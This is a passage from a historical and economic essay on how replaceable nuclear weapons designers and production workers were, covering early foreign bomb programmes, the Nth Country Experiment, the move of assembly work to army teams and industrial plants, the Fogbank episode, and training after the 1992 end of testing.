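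Dennis attributes the 1953 failures partly to a lack of tacit knowledge. However, Livermore had chosen not to copy Los Alamos and was trying an unusual core material that might allow smaller weapons. Experienced designers might have failed with it too, or they might have rejected the idea before testing it. The two tests are therefore weak evidence about what a reader could learn from the Los Alamos documents.

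Livermore's early history helps to show how long a government needs to replace a whole design laboratory. The United States had documents, money and a national supply of fissile material, and it took two and a half years to get a successful second laboratory at Livermore. Officials only began to trust it in 1956. From then on, the designers at Los Alamos could not have stopped American weapons work by resigning together, because the government could have turned to Livermore. Their collective leverage fell even though nobody had written down any more of what designers knew.

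The Soviet team tried to copy the American bomb without anyone who had worked at Los Alamos. Its source was Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist and Soviet spy who had gone to Los Alamos with a British mission and worked on the core of the implosion bomb. In the second half of 1945, Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, received a detailed diagram and description from Fuchs. Khariton's group had ideas of its own but decided a copy would be safer. It tested the copy in 1949, four years later, having taken slightly longer than the Americans took to invent the original.

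When Khariton asked for 70 people to start the design centre, officials asked why he needed so many. He eventually needed many times that number. He recalled that the information from Fuchs had not greatly reduced the experimental work and that his staff had to repeat all the calculations and experiments. They may have repeated some of the work out of caution, since they had good reason to check stolen papers. But much of the difficulty was in engineering. The physicists had little experience of mass production, and in 1948 the government brought in a senior mechanical engineer as Khariton's deputy.

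During those four years the Soviet Union also had to build an industry to make plutonium, so nobody knows how long the design would have taken if the material had been ready. The American example saved the Soviets some effort by letting them pursue fewer approaches at once and concentrate on plutonium.

Besides information, Britain had more than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos, in many different divisions, as members of its wartime mission. They had to leave their written records behind, so they helped compile a manual from memory. Fuchs, whom nobody yet suspected, was especially useful because his spying had given him a reason to remember everything. Britain still needed five years, from 1947 to 1952, to build a bomb. The veterans could list its parts but often did not know how to make them, and other government departments were slow to release skilled staff. The team also changed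 the design, because it did not want an aircraft to take off with a fully assembled weapon.

| Programme | Help with weapon design from an earlier programme | Start | First successful test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Diagram and description from Fuchs | 1945 | 1949 |
| Britain | More than twenty Los Alamos veterans and their manual | 1947 | 1952 |
| Livermore | Los Alamos documents, few experienced designers | 1952 | 1955 |
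| France | None that MacKenzie and Spinardi found | 1955 | 1960 |
| China | Shredded but legible notes that Soviet advisers left behind | about 1955 | 1964 |

The British case suggests that an individual scientist's expertise is worth less to another employer than the scientist might hope. Each veteran knew only one part of the work, and even twenty of them together could not recreate the laboratory from memory.

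### How far the thesis holds

The people who described their judgement to MacKenzie and Spinardi had reasons to exaggerate its importance. Many opposed a ban on nuclear testing, and could argue against one by claiming that nobody could trust the codes without tests. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede this, and add that an elite group may have been justifying its own existence. They reply that a minority of laboratory staff favoured a ban and did not deny the importance of tacit knowledge. Some computing specialists also gave good reasons why their own programs were inadequate, though they might have been expected to defend them.

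That is a fair reply, though it does not show how much of the knowledge was tacit. An employer bargaining with its experts faces the same difficulty when nobody else is qualified to check their claims, as in Crozier's tobacco factories.

The success of foreign programmes is a more serious problem for the thesis. As far as MacKenzie and Spinardi could discover, the first nuclear test by every country after the United States worked. If designers needed skills they could acquire only through testing, some of these tests should have failed. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept this as evidence against a strong version of their claim. One explanation is that each government had spent so much on fissile material that it took great care over the design. Large, simple weapons also leave more room for error than advanced designs close to the point of failure, which most of the interviewees had worked on.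 Livermore could draw on the national stock of material and was free to take risks, which may be why it failed where newcomers abroad succeeded.

The hydrogen bomb fits the thesis less well than the atomic bomb. The United States took seven years to go from its first atomic test to its first thermonuclear test. The Soviet Union took four, Britain five and China three, though France took eight. Later teams knew that a hydrogen bomb was possible. MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviewees were also more confident that explicit knowledge was enough to understand the secondary.

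Iraq's nuclear weapons programme suggests that equipment and published research are not enough without skilled people. From the mid-1970s, Iraq bought computers, useful programs and specialised machinery from Western companies and searched the published literature thoroughly. A shortage of skilled staff was one of the main reasons it still had no bomb in 1991, when international inspectors began to dismantle the programme. The evidence is not decisive, because in 1981 Israel had bombed the reactor that might have supplied Iraq with plutonium.

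MacKenzie and Spinardi also list reasons why reinvention would be easier than the original work. Everyone would know that the weapons were possible. Engineers could learn some of the relevant skills from the nuclear power industry or from work with conventional explosives. A country might also settle for a much cruder weapon than existing programmes had built. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, argued in the 1970s that a small group with fissile material could make a crude weapon, but he later co-authored an analysis that gave more weight to the skills required. No known attempt would settle the question.

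Dennis's more limited claim fits this record better. He argues that a lack of tacit knowledge will probably make a programme fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, but is unlikely to stop it. In the bargaining formula, this makes L, the employer's loss, large but finite, even if every designer leaves. A government in an arms race may pay a great deal to avoid a delay of three or four years, but one that is in no hurry can refuse the designers' demands and train replacements.

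### Three physicists and a library

In the 1960s Livermore tested how much a new team could do with published information. The project was called the Nth Country Experiment, with N standing for the unknown number of countries that might eventually have nuclear weapons. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified records, has released the surviving documents, with most of the technical content blacked out.

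The experiment began in the spring of 1964 with two physicists who had just finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. None was a weapons specialist. Dobson had worked on beta decay and the magnetic properties of nuclei, Pipkorn on solids, and Selden on liquid helium. The laboratory asked them for a credible bomb design with a "militarily significant yield", so that building a few would improve a small nation's diplomatic position.

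*Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969) sets out the experiment's rules. The physicists could use any unclassified literature and ask the laboratory for calculations and experiments, which its staff would carry out using only open information and techniques. The staff answered only what they were asked, even when they could see the physicists going in the wrong direction. The organisers excluded fabrication and engineering problems and ignored the problem of making fissile material.

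The organisers allowed only written messages between the physicists and the committee that supervised them, because a raised eyebrow might give something away. They evidently believed that an experienced designer could pass on useful knowledge without meaning to. The rule was sensible, but it could not remove all of the laboratory's experience from the project, because skilled people still performed the experiments, and a small nation might not have such people.

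The physicists finished their report in December 1966. They had chosen the more difficult implosion method over a gun-type design, partly because they found it more interesting. Two Livermore reviewers commented that a government that wanted quick results might have chosen differently. The project took about three person-years, nearly half of which went into the final report and other documentation.

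Nobody built the bomb, but in April 1967 the laboratory told the physicists to assume a test had taken place and gave them the results it had calculated. According to Dobson and colleagues, the committee then held a party with a cake that read "Welcome to the Club". In a later version, which Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) repeats, the physicists had to wait until after a long lecture tour, when a Livermore designer told them the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", similar in size to the Hiroshima explosion. In both versions the verdict came from Livermore's own experts, and the details of their assessment are still secret.

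The result was a credible design, a set of plans that experts expected to work, but it is often retold as something larger. *No Experience Necessary* (Stober, 2003) credits the three in its summary line with designing "a working atom bomb", and Nautilus concludes that fissile material, not scientific know-how, limited a country. Building a working weapon also requires making the materials, shaping and joining the parts, and assembling them without spoiling anything, tasks that had given the Soviet and British teams so much trouble. According to the National Security Archive, C. R. Henry's cost estimate, in an appendix to the laboratory's summary report, allowed for a reactor, factories for explosives and components, and several hundred employees.

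Within its limits, the experiment is strong evidence against the idea that basic bomb design needed a rare apprenticeship. By 1967 a government that lost a designer of simple atomic bombs could have found a capable replacement in a year or two, if it could recruit good physicists. James Frank, the Livermore designer who wrote the 1969 report with Dobson and Selden, did not think just any three physicists could have done it, and he put these three in the top quarter of American doctoral physicists. Unlike the wartime scientists, the team also knew that a bomb was possible and could read two decades of published work on explosives and reactors.

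The experiment shows much less about advanced weapons. According to the National Security Archive, the physicists believed that their atomic bomb was credible without a test, but saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without one. A government that wanted boosted primaries and small hydrogen bombs therefore still depended on people with test experience. The designers with the most leverage were probably those who worked on weapons with the smallest margins against failure, but only as long as the government wanted such weapons.

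### Designers and everyone else

Designers at Livermore had a high opinion of themselves. Gusterson (2005) quotes a song from the laboratory in which a designer tells his successors that they can mentor anyone they like, "but you'll never find designers like me". The sociologist Benjamin Sims argues that designers were less exceptional than they thought. In his account, the knowledge behind a nuclear weapon was spread over many specialities, and "transactional" knowledge connected them by allowing people in one speciality to work with those in another.

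For example, when a part was scratched, an inspector at the plant had to notice the scratch and describe it in terms a designer could understand. The designer had to know enough about how the plant made the part to interpret the description, and the plant then had to act on the answer. Without this shared understanding, the inspector and the designer could both be excellent at their jobs and still be of little use to each other.

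MacKenzie and Spinardi's evidence partly supports Sims. They describe the skills of machinists and other production workers, and report that making high explosives to the necessary standard was partly an art. But nearly all of their interviewees worked in the laboratories, and few people describe their colleagues' skills as carefully as their own. Interviews at the plants might have made the machinists look like the indispensable ones.

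If Sims is right, designers had to share their leverage with many other people. A government that needs both designers and machinists loses production when either group walks out. Suppose it loses 1 unit of value for each month without weapons, and needs 60 months to replace the designers but only 12 to replace the machinists. It then loses 60 units if the designers all leave and 12 if the machinists do. The designers still have more leverage, but only because they take longer to replace, not because they alone understand the bomb.

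Transactional knowledge also widens the gap between the leverage of one designer and that of the whole team. A new designer can learn from experienced colleagues whom to ask at the plant and which answers to trust. If the whole team leaves, its replacements have to work this out for themselves, even if they are all good physicists.

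## How soldiers and factories took over the making of bombs

By early February 1946, all eight men who had led Los Alamos's seven technical divisions during the war had left, including the physicists Enrico Fermi and Hans Bethe. The theorist Carson Mark recalled in a discussion in the laboratory's magazine, Los Alamos Science (1983), that the staff had shrunk to a half, or perhaps a third, of its wartime size by the end of 1945. The government responded by spreading the work, and by mid-1953 the laboratory had handed nearly all of its production tasks to the army and to industry.

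### Why people left and who replaced them

*Manhattan District History* (Truslow and Smith, 1961), an official account written in 1946 and 1947, describes a staff at Los Alamos with little reason to stay. Universities wanted their professors back and were offering higher salaries to compete for physicists. Graduate students had degrees to finish. About 1,600 enlisted men, many with technical training, wanted only to leave the military. Nobody knew whether the laboratory had a future, and one of its most senior members thought it should become a monument. According to OSTI's *Los Alamos After the War*, a history from the US Energy Department, morale was at its lowest in February 1946, when the water pipes froze for several weeks and trucks brought water up from the Rio Grande.

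Peace had improved the scientists' outside options in the bargaining formula, so the laboratory had to offer more. In February 1946 it adopted a new salary scale to compete with other employers. It also paid a premium to recruit staff for Operation Crossroads, two bomb tests against ships at Bikini Atoll that summer, because most scientists disliked the project. But the laboratory also applied pressure. In May it announced that from September it would stop paying most people's fares home when they left, and those who had been undecided made up their minds.

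Losing its famous division leaders harmed Los Alamos less than might be expected, because in nearly every division the new leader already had long experience there, often in a senior post. The wartime leaders had trained their successors by working with them, so replacing a leader took little time. Many who left also agreed to return as consultants.

Writing the knowledge down went much more slowly. In August 1945 the laboratory planned a technical encyclopedia of 17 volumes, with Bethe and another physicist, David Inglis, in charge. Both soon left. By January 1947 the laboratory had issued two volumes and two thirds of another. Truslow and Smith explain that many authors were reluctant or unable to finish their chapters after leaving, while those who remained had to run one programme while describing an earlier one. Two divisions had more success with short manuals on assembling and handling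 weapons and on making explosives and detonators. Illustrators drew the parts separated so that readers could see how they fitted together. People may have finished these manuals because specific readers needed them soon.

### Three letters about production

Norris Bradbury, a physicist and naval reserve officer, had succeeded Oppenheimer as director in October 1945. In a letter to General Groves in August 1946, he warned that the country's greatest atomic weakness was its lack of an organisation able to assemble a bomb at short notice. The historian James Abrahamson, who describes the letter in *American Diplomacy*, adds that Bradbury thought the parts could be made in less time than it would take to gather and train a crew. How soon the United States could use a new bomb therefore depended on how quickly it could replace the assemblers.

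Operation Crossroads had made the shortage worse. It occupied about one eighth of the laboratory's staff, and so many of the assembly group went to the Pacific that hardly anyone trained in the work stayed behind. The bomb was also difficult to assemble. Mark recalled that the first bombs almost required graduate scientists to assemble them, because an assembler had to understand what each piece did before he could say that it fitted. "Or, 'It fits well enough,'" added Richard Baker, a metallurgist who had worked on the bomb's plutonium. Designers later used the same kind of judgement when a factory reported a scratched part.

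The second letter came from John Manley, who had drawn up the first plan for Los Alamos in 1942. He wrote to Groves on 24 September 1946, his last day at the laboratory. *Production work up for grabs*, a history from the Y-12 weapons plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, reports that Manley thought the rapid loss of scientists was endangering national security, because the laboratory could not maintain the atomic strength the country had advertised to the world. He recommended that a military organisation take over production, stockpiling and inspection at another site, and that Los Alamos become a civilian design laboratory. Groves and Colonel Kenneth Nichols, another senior officer of the Manhattan Project, had reached similar conclusions about six months earlier, so Manley's letter is better evidence of what scientists wanted than of what caused the transfer.

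On 14 November Bradbury wrote to the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body that was to take over the programme on 1 January 1947. He suggested moving as much routine production as possible out of Los Alamos. He wrote that this would help in "disseminating the knowledge of the necessary techniques" and make a serious accident at Los Alamos less damaging to the nation. Although Bradbury was the experts' own director, his argument was one that an employer worried about depending on a few experts might make.

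Bradbury told the Commission that long-range research would be strangled if the laboratory remained responsible for the complete weapon. Baker remembered that Bradbury wanted to move production out of the laboratory so that he could start a large programme of research on plutonium and related elements. Unlike the maintenance workers in Crozier's tobacco factories, who guarded their knowledge because it was the source of their power, Bradbury wanted to give away knowledge of work he regarded as a burden and keep the work he valued, which was research and the design of the nuclear parts. These letters record the views of leaders, though, and the technicians who did the production work may have felt differently about losing it.

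### Sixty officers at Sandia

Groves had started to form an assembly unit before Bradbury's warning reached him. He chose to base it at Sandia Base, near Albuquerque in New Mexico, where the laboratory was already moving its ordnance engineers, known as Z Division. In July 1946 he sent Colonel Gilbert Dorland to check on progress. Dorland, a 33-year-old engineer who had built airfields during the war, reported problems, and Groves told him to fix them. Dorland activated a special engineer battalion on 19 August.

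About 60 young officers formed the core of the unit. One of them recalls in *Engineer Memoirs*, an army oral history, that Groves went through the register of West Point graduates and considered only the top 50 or so in each class. The officers had engineering degrees, but Dorland said none of them had studied atomic energy. At first they taught one another. Each instructor received a subject, such as electronics or explosives, and had to prepare a course for the others. John Ord, an officer with a doctorate who had directed a wartime radar school, joined Dorland to set up a school for later recruits.

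Many scientists doubted that soldiers could ever assemble the implosion bomb, the design used at Nagasaki. It had hundreds of parts, and a team of experts took about a week to put it together. Abrahamson thinks the scientists were biased against the military, but he accepts that they had reasons for doubt. Some parts ran down or deteriorated within days, so the army could not assemble bombs in peacetime and store them. Teams would have to assemble them as part of any attack, and in a war with the Soviet Union they would have to do this repeatedly at overseas bases.

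Dorland divided the work among three teams rather than trying to turn each officer into a physicist. The nuclear team looked after the bomb's core and trained beside the scientists at Los Alamos. The electrical team took a short course in electronics and learned to test and assemble the electrical systems. The mechanical team studied explosives and assembled the main body of the weapon. Each officer had less to learn than a scientist who understood the whole device, and the three teams could work at the same time.

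They then repeated their tasks until they were fast. The first complete assembly was very slow, but assembly time soon fell from days to hours as the officers practiced and changed the procedure. They tested parts in the storage area before an exercise and prepared some of the larger sections in advance. By the end of 1946, the unit had assembled a bomb and loaded it on a B-29 bomber.

The time fell from days to hours partly because of greater skill and partly because three teams worked in parallel. Early testing also moved some of the work to before the clock started. The comparison therefore does not show that an officer could do in an hour what had taken a physicist a day. How the teams saved the time hardly mattered to the government, which needed a bomb quickly.

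The officers became able to replace the scientists mainly by attending lectures by leading physicists and spending weeks at Los Alamos watching the staff at work. Collins's laser builders had similarly needed to visit a laboratory with a working laser. Dorland also divided the work so that each person had to know less. A scientist who could assemble the whole bomb had been hard to replace, but now the army needed to replace only a member of one team, who had learned one third of the job.

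Unlike civilian apprentices, the officers could not resign in the middle of a crisis. The soldiers' knowledge was as tacit as the scientists' had been, but it gave them far less bargaining power.

### Operation AJAX

Between 15 and 25 November 1947, the unit tried to show that it could work without the laboratory's facilities. In an exercise called Operation AJAX, Dorland's team took the parts of six bombs from storage at an airfield near Sandia, partly assembled them, and loaded them into aircraft along with a portable building and its equipment. The team flew a long, roundabout route to imitate an exhausting journey overseas, then landed at Wendover Field in Utah, which stood in for a foreign base. There the team finished assembling and testing the bombs and gave them to the air force's atomic bombing group.

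The group flew practice missions with the bombs, brought five back, and dropped the sixth at a naval test station in California. That bomb had no fissile core, but its conventional explosive went off at the right height.

AJAX came 15 months after Dorland activated the battalion, so it took roughly that long to replace the scientists as assemblers. That estimate depends on favourable conditions, since the army had its pick of recent graduates and the scientists helped to train them. Dropping one bomb without a core was also a limited test of the workmanship. The Sandstone tests at Eniwetok Atoll in the Pacific in the spring of 1948 were better evidence, because teams of Dorland's men assembled all three devices that the Commission exploded there.

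The exercise also showed that the soldiers still depended on people elsewhere. Many of the stored parts, which the Commission's staff looked after, needed long repairs before they could be used. The army sent three officers to work inside Z Division, where they inspected parts from manufacturers and from storage. Abrahamson reports that one of them, Bob Pearce, who had just finished graduate study in aeronautical engineering, also found an electrical design error that would have stopped the next model of the bomb from exploding. Abrahamson's account relies heavily on the officers' memoirs and letters, so it probably gives their work full credit.

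Once one team had learned the job, it could teach others. A navy team trained at Sandia assembled a bomb aboard an aircraft carrier in November 1948, and the air force had its first two certified teams by the end of that year. By January 1949 Dorland's unit had seven fully qualified teams and was well on the way to forming another 14 by mid-1950. With so many teams, the government no longer depended on any one of them.

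The army did not take over development. For a time, officials had planned to put soldiers in charge at Sandia, with civilian employees supporting them, but they changed their minds during 1946. Truslow and Smith explain that people thought soldiers had the wrong temperament and interests for running development work. Scientists and engineers could therefore lose their importance in assembling bombs and still be hard to replace as designers.

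### A bomb that factories could build

Engineers were meanwhile trying to make the assemblers' skill unnecessary. Soon after the war, Z Division had concluded that the Nagasaki bomb was "a scientific gadget" and "certainly not a weapon", because using it required many highly trained people. The division set out to make the bomb easier to produce, simplify the work at a forward base and, as far as possible, do without highly skilled assemblers. The military also complained that the bomb barely fitted into the aircraft that had to carry it, and that workers at Los Alamos had made each one separately, without a standard model that a manufacturer could copy.

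Progress was slow at first, partly because Crossroads took many of the engineers. In his letter of November 1946, Bradbury admitted that the laboratory had not made satisfactory progress on this side of the weapon. The redesigned bomb was the Mark 4. Furman (1988) writes in *Sandia National Laboratories* that the 1948 tests confirmed its design so well that making parts for it took priority over completing bombs of the existing model. He dates the end of handcrafted weapons to the Mark 4, after which factories made the parts in quantity and workers put them together on assembly lines.

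This change to the product reduced the value of the skill for everyone who had it. The officers at Sandia had spent two years learning to do what only scientists had done before. They now realised that the military would soon need fewer teams like theirs, because the improved bombs could be stored for long periods.

The stockpile had started to grow before the new model arrived. In June 1947 the country was making less than one bomb every two months. A year later it had 50 cores for implosion bombs and 53 sets of the other main parts. Workers could make a few dozen weapons by hand, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, wanted 400 by January 1951. In May 1949 the Commission expected to reach that target.

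### From one laboratory to a network of plants

In mid-1947 the bombs entering the stockpile were still made in laboratories, and the country had only one source for each major component. If the people at any one source had left, production would have stopped. Over the next six years the Commission hired industrial companies to run specialised plants. Furman gives the date each plant joined the network.

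| Year | Plant | Company | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | Y-12, Tennessee | Union Carbide | Uranium parts |
| 1947 | Burlington, Iowa | Mason & Hanger | Explosives and final assembly |
| 1948 | Mound, Ohio | Monsanto | Detonators and other small explosive parts |
| 1949 | Kansas City, Missouri | Bendix | Electrical and mechanical parts |
| 1951 | Rocky Flats, Colorado | Dow Chemical | Plutonium parts |
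| 1951 | Pantex, Texas | Mason & Hanger | Explosives and final assembly |
| 1952 | Albuquerque, New Mexico | American Car & Foundry | Casings for hydrogen bombs |
| 1953 | Savannah River, South Carolina | DuPont | Plutonium and tritium |

Several methods helped to move the work out of Los Alamos. The laboratory had learned to cast full-size explosive charges on a production line by October 1945, which meant that much of the necessary skill was already built into equipment and procedures when a navy plant in California took over routine casting in 1946. Monsanto's employees came to Los Alamos to learn in person how to make another component. Standard models then allowed different manufacturers to make parts to the same specification. Codification was most useful at this last stage, after engineers had settled on a design and Los Alamos had been making the parts for some time.

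Baker guessed that no one could have built a bomb outside Los Alamos until at least five years after the war. Workers at Hanford, the plutonium plant in Washington State, had started to make some of the parts earlier, but Los Alamos still had to assemble them. Five years is a long time, given that Los Alamos was trying to help its replacements. But it includes the time the Commission needed to choose contractors and build factories, so it overstates how long newcomers took to learn the work. The government also felt little urgency until the Soviet test of 1949.

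During those years the laboratory as a whole had considerable leverage, even though it had found new division leaders within months. It used some of this leverage to shape its own programme. Mark recalled that for four or five years after 1947, officials in Washington knew so little about what was possible that they asked for the laboratory's proposals or accepted them. But neither he nor Baker described anyone threatening to withhold production, which the laboratory was trying to get rid of.

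The University of California, which managed Los Alamos under contract, was even more eager to give up Sandia. In June 1947 one of its officials, Robert Underhill, complained to Bradbury that the Sandia matter had "gotten out of hand". The regents thought it improper for the university to take part in weapons production. Bradbury wrote in November 1948 that he contributed very little to Sandia's technical direction and that Los Alamos lacked the right engineering background. The laboratory's Technical Board, a group of its scientists, also wanted to cut ties with Sandia. The university formally asked to leave by 1 July 1949, "or sooner".

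The Commission asked Mervin Kelly of Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, to study Los Alamos and Sandia. He praised Los Alamos as the best government laboratory he knew, but thought an industrial company should run Sandia as a production organisation. President Truman wrote to the head of AT&T in May 1949, and the company's manufacturing subsidiary, Western Electric, took over Sandia on 1 November without charging a fee. The scientists had persuaded the government that somebody else would do production work better, and had not refused to do it or demanded more money for it.

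### Fogbank

The transfer of the 1940s succeeded while the people who knew the work were still available to teach it. The government later lost the ability to make a material it had produced in the 1980s. The material, code-named Fogbank, is part of the W76 warhead for the Trident submarine missile, and its details are secret. When the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons, set out to refurbish these warheads, it needed to make Fogbank again.

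Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office reported in *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) that the agency running the programme had kept few records of how workers made the material in the 1980s, and that almost all the staff who knew how to make it had retired or left. The old facility was gone too, so the agency needed a new one at Y-12. According to domain-b's *US forgets how to manufacture Trident missile warhead component* (2009), a news report on the audit, the problem delayed the programme by at least a year and cost an extra $69 million.

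NNSA finished the first refurbished W76 in September 2008, a year late, according to the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group. Besides lost knowledge, the association blames an unrealistic timetable, disagreements over safety procedures and poor management. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, another advocacy group, concluded from the audit that bad planning and management mattered at least as much as the shortage of trained workers. Each explanation had its political uses, since a shortage of skills, unlike bad management, could support a case for new weapons and facilities. But the other failures were real, so the $69 million probably overstates what the agency would have saved by keeping its experts or better records.

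The agency lacked records, and it had also let its experienced workers leave and its old equipment shut down. Either the workers or the equipment would have made the lack of records easier to overcome. In the 1980s a Fogbank worker may have been easy to replace, because colleagues could train a newcomer on the existing line. Once production stopped and those colleagues left, replacing a worker would have taken longer, even though no one had invented a new technique. Few of the former workers could have gained from this, because they could not know when, or whether, the agency would want the material again.

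Fuller records would have helped, but they might not have been enough, because people record only what they know matters. Workers who make the same material every week are likely to record the settings they adjust, but they have little reason to record something that never varies, such as the supplier of an ingredient or the way somebody cleans a tank. If a later factory changes one of these, its staff can follow every written instruction and still fail. The Iranian technicians who assembled centrifuges with bare hands had plenty of documents, but did not know they needed gloves. The best way to find such gaps is to have newcomers make the product from the written instructions while experienced workers are still there to watch and notice what the newcomers do differently.

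## How new designers were trained and what the end of testing changed

Most of the workers who knew how to make Fogbank had nobody to teach before they left. Weapons designers avoided this problem for more than four decades because each generation trained the next as they prepared nuclear tests together. In 1992 Congress stopped the tests, and the laboratories had to find another way to train new designers.

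### Learning on the test programme

Recruits arrived knowing some physics but nothing about weapons, because no university could teach classified material. MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviewees thought a new designer took about five years to become useful and ten to complete the training. They estimated that the country had roughly eighty designers around 1976 and about fifty in the late 1980s. These numbers don't come from staff records, but they suggest that the profession was small and shrinking before the Cold War ended.

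Even if a designer takes ten years to train, a laboratory that hires steadily can replace a senior designer almost at once, because it always has some people with five years' experience and others with ten. If careers last 30 years, a profession of fifty needs one or two recruits a year to keep its size. But a laboratory that stops hiring for several years will later have a gap in experience that it cannot fill by spending more.

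In *Representing Time* (2002), the anthropologist Laura McNamara describes how trainees learned from what she calls the design-and-test cycle. Each cycle began with an idea for a new design or a question about an existing one, and lasted six months to five years. Several cycles overlapped, so a trainee could watch one device explode while colleagues were still arguing about the next.

McNamara spent six years at Los Alamos from 1997, first as a doctoral student, and gives more detail in *TRUTH is Generated HERE* (2006). When the designers were ready, they issued a formal release, and hundreds of people started work. Engineers built the device and the rack that held it, physicists prepared instruments, and drillers made a hole in the Nevada desert. A complicated test could cost tens of millions of dollars. No single person understood everything about a test. Newcomers joined one group of specialists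 and took on more responsibility as they learned.

The explosion tested the design in a way that neither the newcomer nor the senior reviewers controlled. If the yield was far from the prediction, the reviewers had been wrong as well as the newcomer. One senior designer, whom McNamara calls Robert, told her that his profession had never needed anything like a bar exam, because the tests had shown who was good.

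The tests also persuaded the armed forces to trust the designers. The tests provided little statistical evidence, because the laboratories could rarely afford to repeat one and usually wanted to move on to the next weapon. McNamara argues that military planners trusted the designers as a group because of their long record of building devices that worked. Officials could not check the designers' judgement, but each successful explosion gave them a reason to keep relying on it.

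### What the codes took over

Designers built part of their craft into computer codes. Whenever staff adjusted a code to reproduce a test, they stored some of what they had learned from the explosion in a form that colleagues could use without them. By the 1980s a recruit could run calculations far beyond what the wartime laboratory could do. This codification made people whose main skill was calculating easy to replace.

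Users of a simulation code had to learn, from experience or from a colleague, which problems it could not handle. Joyce Guzik, who helps run the current training course at Los Alamos, wants students to estimate the answer before they start a simulation, and then to ask how they would know that the result was right. "So often, we run the simulation and assume it is right," she says in *Learning the business* (Laird, 2025).

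Codes also have to be maintained by people who understand them. One problem designers faced after the Cold War, according to Gusterson, was converting two-dimensional codes written for Cray supercomputers into three-dimensional codes for machines that run many calculations in parallel. The programmers presumably had to decide which of the old approximations to keep, and to do that they needed to know why each one had been added.

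Codification therefore reduced the laboratories' need for people to do routine calculations and made them depend more on those who knew where a code would fail. While testing continued, a young designer could learn this by predicting a test's result and seeing the prediction turn out wrong.

### The last test

Los Alamos exploded a device called Divider under the Nevada desert on 23 September 1992. Congress had just voted for a nine-month moratorium on testing. It took effect on 1 October, and the government renewed it indefinitely in 1995. Half-finished experiments were left hanging over their test shafts. The government had also cancelled its orders for new weapons in June 1992, so designers lost most of their design work as well as the tests.

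Los Alamos's total workforce fell from about 15,600 to under 12,500 between 1993 and 1995. From 1993 to 1996 the laboratory hired about 115 scientists and engineers while more than 400 left. McNamara takes the hiring and departure figures from the Commission on Maintaining United States Nuclear Weapons Expertise (1999), often called the Chiles Commission, which Congress created to plan how the weapons complex could recruit and keep staff without testing. The drop in hiring may have done as much damage as the end of testing, because it removed the supply of partly trained people from which the laboratory had always replaced its experts.

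The laboratories still had to certify the weapons, a formal judgement they make every year that each type will work as intended. During the Cold War, the armed forces usually replaced a weapon after 15 to 20 years, before its parts grew too old. After 1992, the laboratories had to certify ageing weapons that the government planned to keep indefinitely, and their junior staff would never see one explode. Robert, the senior designer, asked McNamara, "Now who certifies the experts?"

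In 1995 the Department of Energy adopted a programme called Science-Based Stockpile Stewardship, which aimed to predict a weapon's behaviour from basic physics. Designers had been unable to do this when they could still test. Scientists would combine better simulations with data from old tests, inspections of stored weapons, and small experiments. Some of these experiments use plutonium but are subcritical, so they never start a growing chain reaction.

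Many people at Los Alamos doubted that the expertise would last long enough. Scientists there told the Los Angeles Times (1995) that unless the laboratories recorded what their staff knew, the country might be unable to maintain its weapons in 10 or 20 years. They were seeking support for the recording project, so they had an incentive to sound pessimistic. More than 30 years later the laboratories are still maintaining the weapons, but they did record a good deal, so the warning may have been reasonable at the time.

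### The TITANS course

In 1996 Los Alamos founded the Theoretical Institute for Thermonuclear and Nuclear Studies, or TITANS, which staff often describe as a graduate school in nuclear weapons. According to Laird, the course lasts three years and takes 10 to 15 students from the divisions for theoretical design and computational physics, who spend up to 20 hours a week on it. McNamara, who watched classes in 1999, called it a two-year course, so the laboratory may have lengthened it since.

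The students include engineers, chemists, materials scientists and several kinds of physicist, and none arrives knowing every subject that weapons physics requires. The first part of the course helps them find out what they are missing. Much of the rest concerns the codes. Students learn how changing the inputs alters a simulation and how to check the output against a back-of-the-envelope calculation. In the final year, each student writes a thesis on a current or possible future problem with a weapon and defends it before a panel, which passes or fails the student.

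The panel gives students the kind of examination that Robert said his profession had never needed. In the 1990s its members were senior designers, many with test experience, who could tell whether a student reasoned as they did. But if the whole panel shared a mistaken belief about how a weapon behaves, a good student would probably learn it too, whereas a nuclear test could have revealed the mistake to both the student and the examiners.

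The lecturers also passed on things that would not have fitted into a textbook. McNamara heard designers who had started in the 1960s break off from the physics to tell stories about embarrassing failures and about colleagues who had made a device work when everyone expected it to fail. She thinks these stories gave newcomers a shared stock of examples and jokes to reason with. They may also have shown students roughly how often confident people had been wrong, which is useful for designers who will never see a test.

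If one class runs at a time, TITANS produces perhaps three to five graduates a year. Not all become designers, but a profession of about fifty needs only one or two recruits a year, so Los Alamos can probably train enough. Training them is expensive, since a student may put close to 3,000 hours into the course over three years. This fits Stole and Zwiebel's point that spare experts are expensive when training is long.

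Teaching design also attracted suspicion. Sandia, the engineering laboratory, had young engineers work on a guidance system for bombs and planned a flight test. Its managers described the project as an exercise to keep design skills sharp. In 1998 critics accused Sandia of evading Congress's limits on weapons design, and the exercise ended abruptly. A project realistic enough to teach design looks to outsiders like work on a new weapon, so political opposition can interrupt training even when teachers and students are available.

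### Archives, recordings and online courses

The laboratories also tried to record what their older staff knew. In the early 1990s Los Alamos began to archive drawings, memos, reports and the input files for its codes. Livermore started a similar project in 1993, which grew a year later into a group that included other weapons sites and Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment. Sandia filmed experts discussing projects they had worked on together, then made transcripts and an index so that staff could search the recordings.

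None of the laboratories fully committed to this work. Their managers cared more about the weapons in service, and the people who ran archives often struggled for money. Secrecy was another obstacle. In 1999, when Los Alamos was already in trouble over security, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists warned that a searchable network of weapons knowledge would be an extraordinary target for spies. McNamara reports that nobody built one. The economists who studied codification considered the expense of writing a codebook, but a weapons laboratory must also consider the risk that an enemy will read it.

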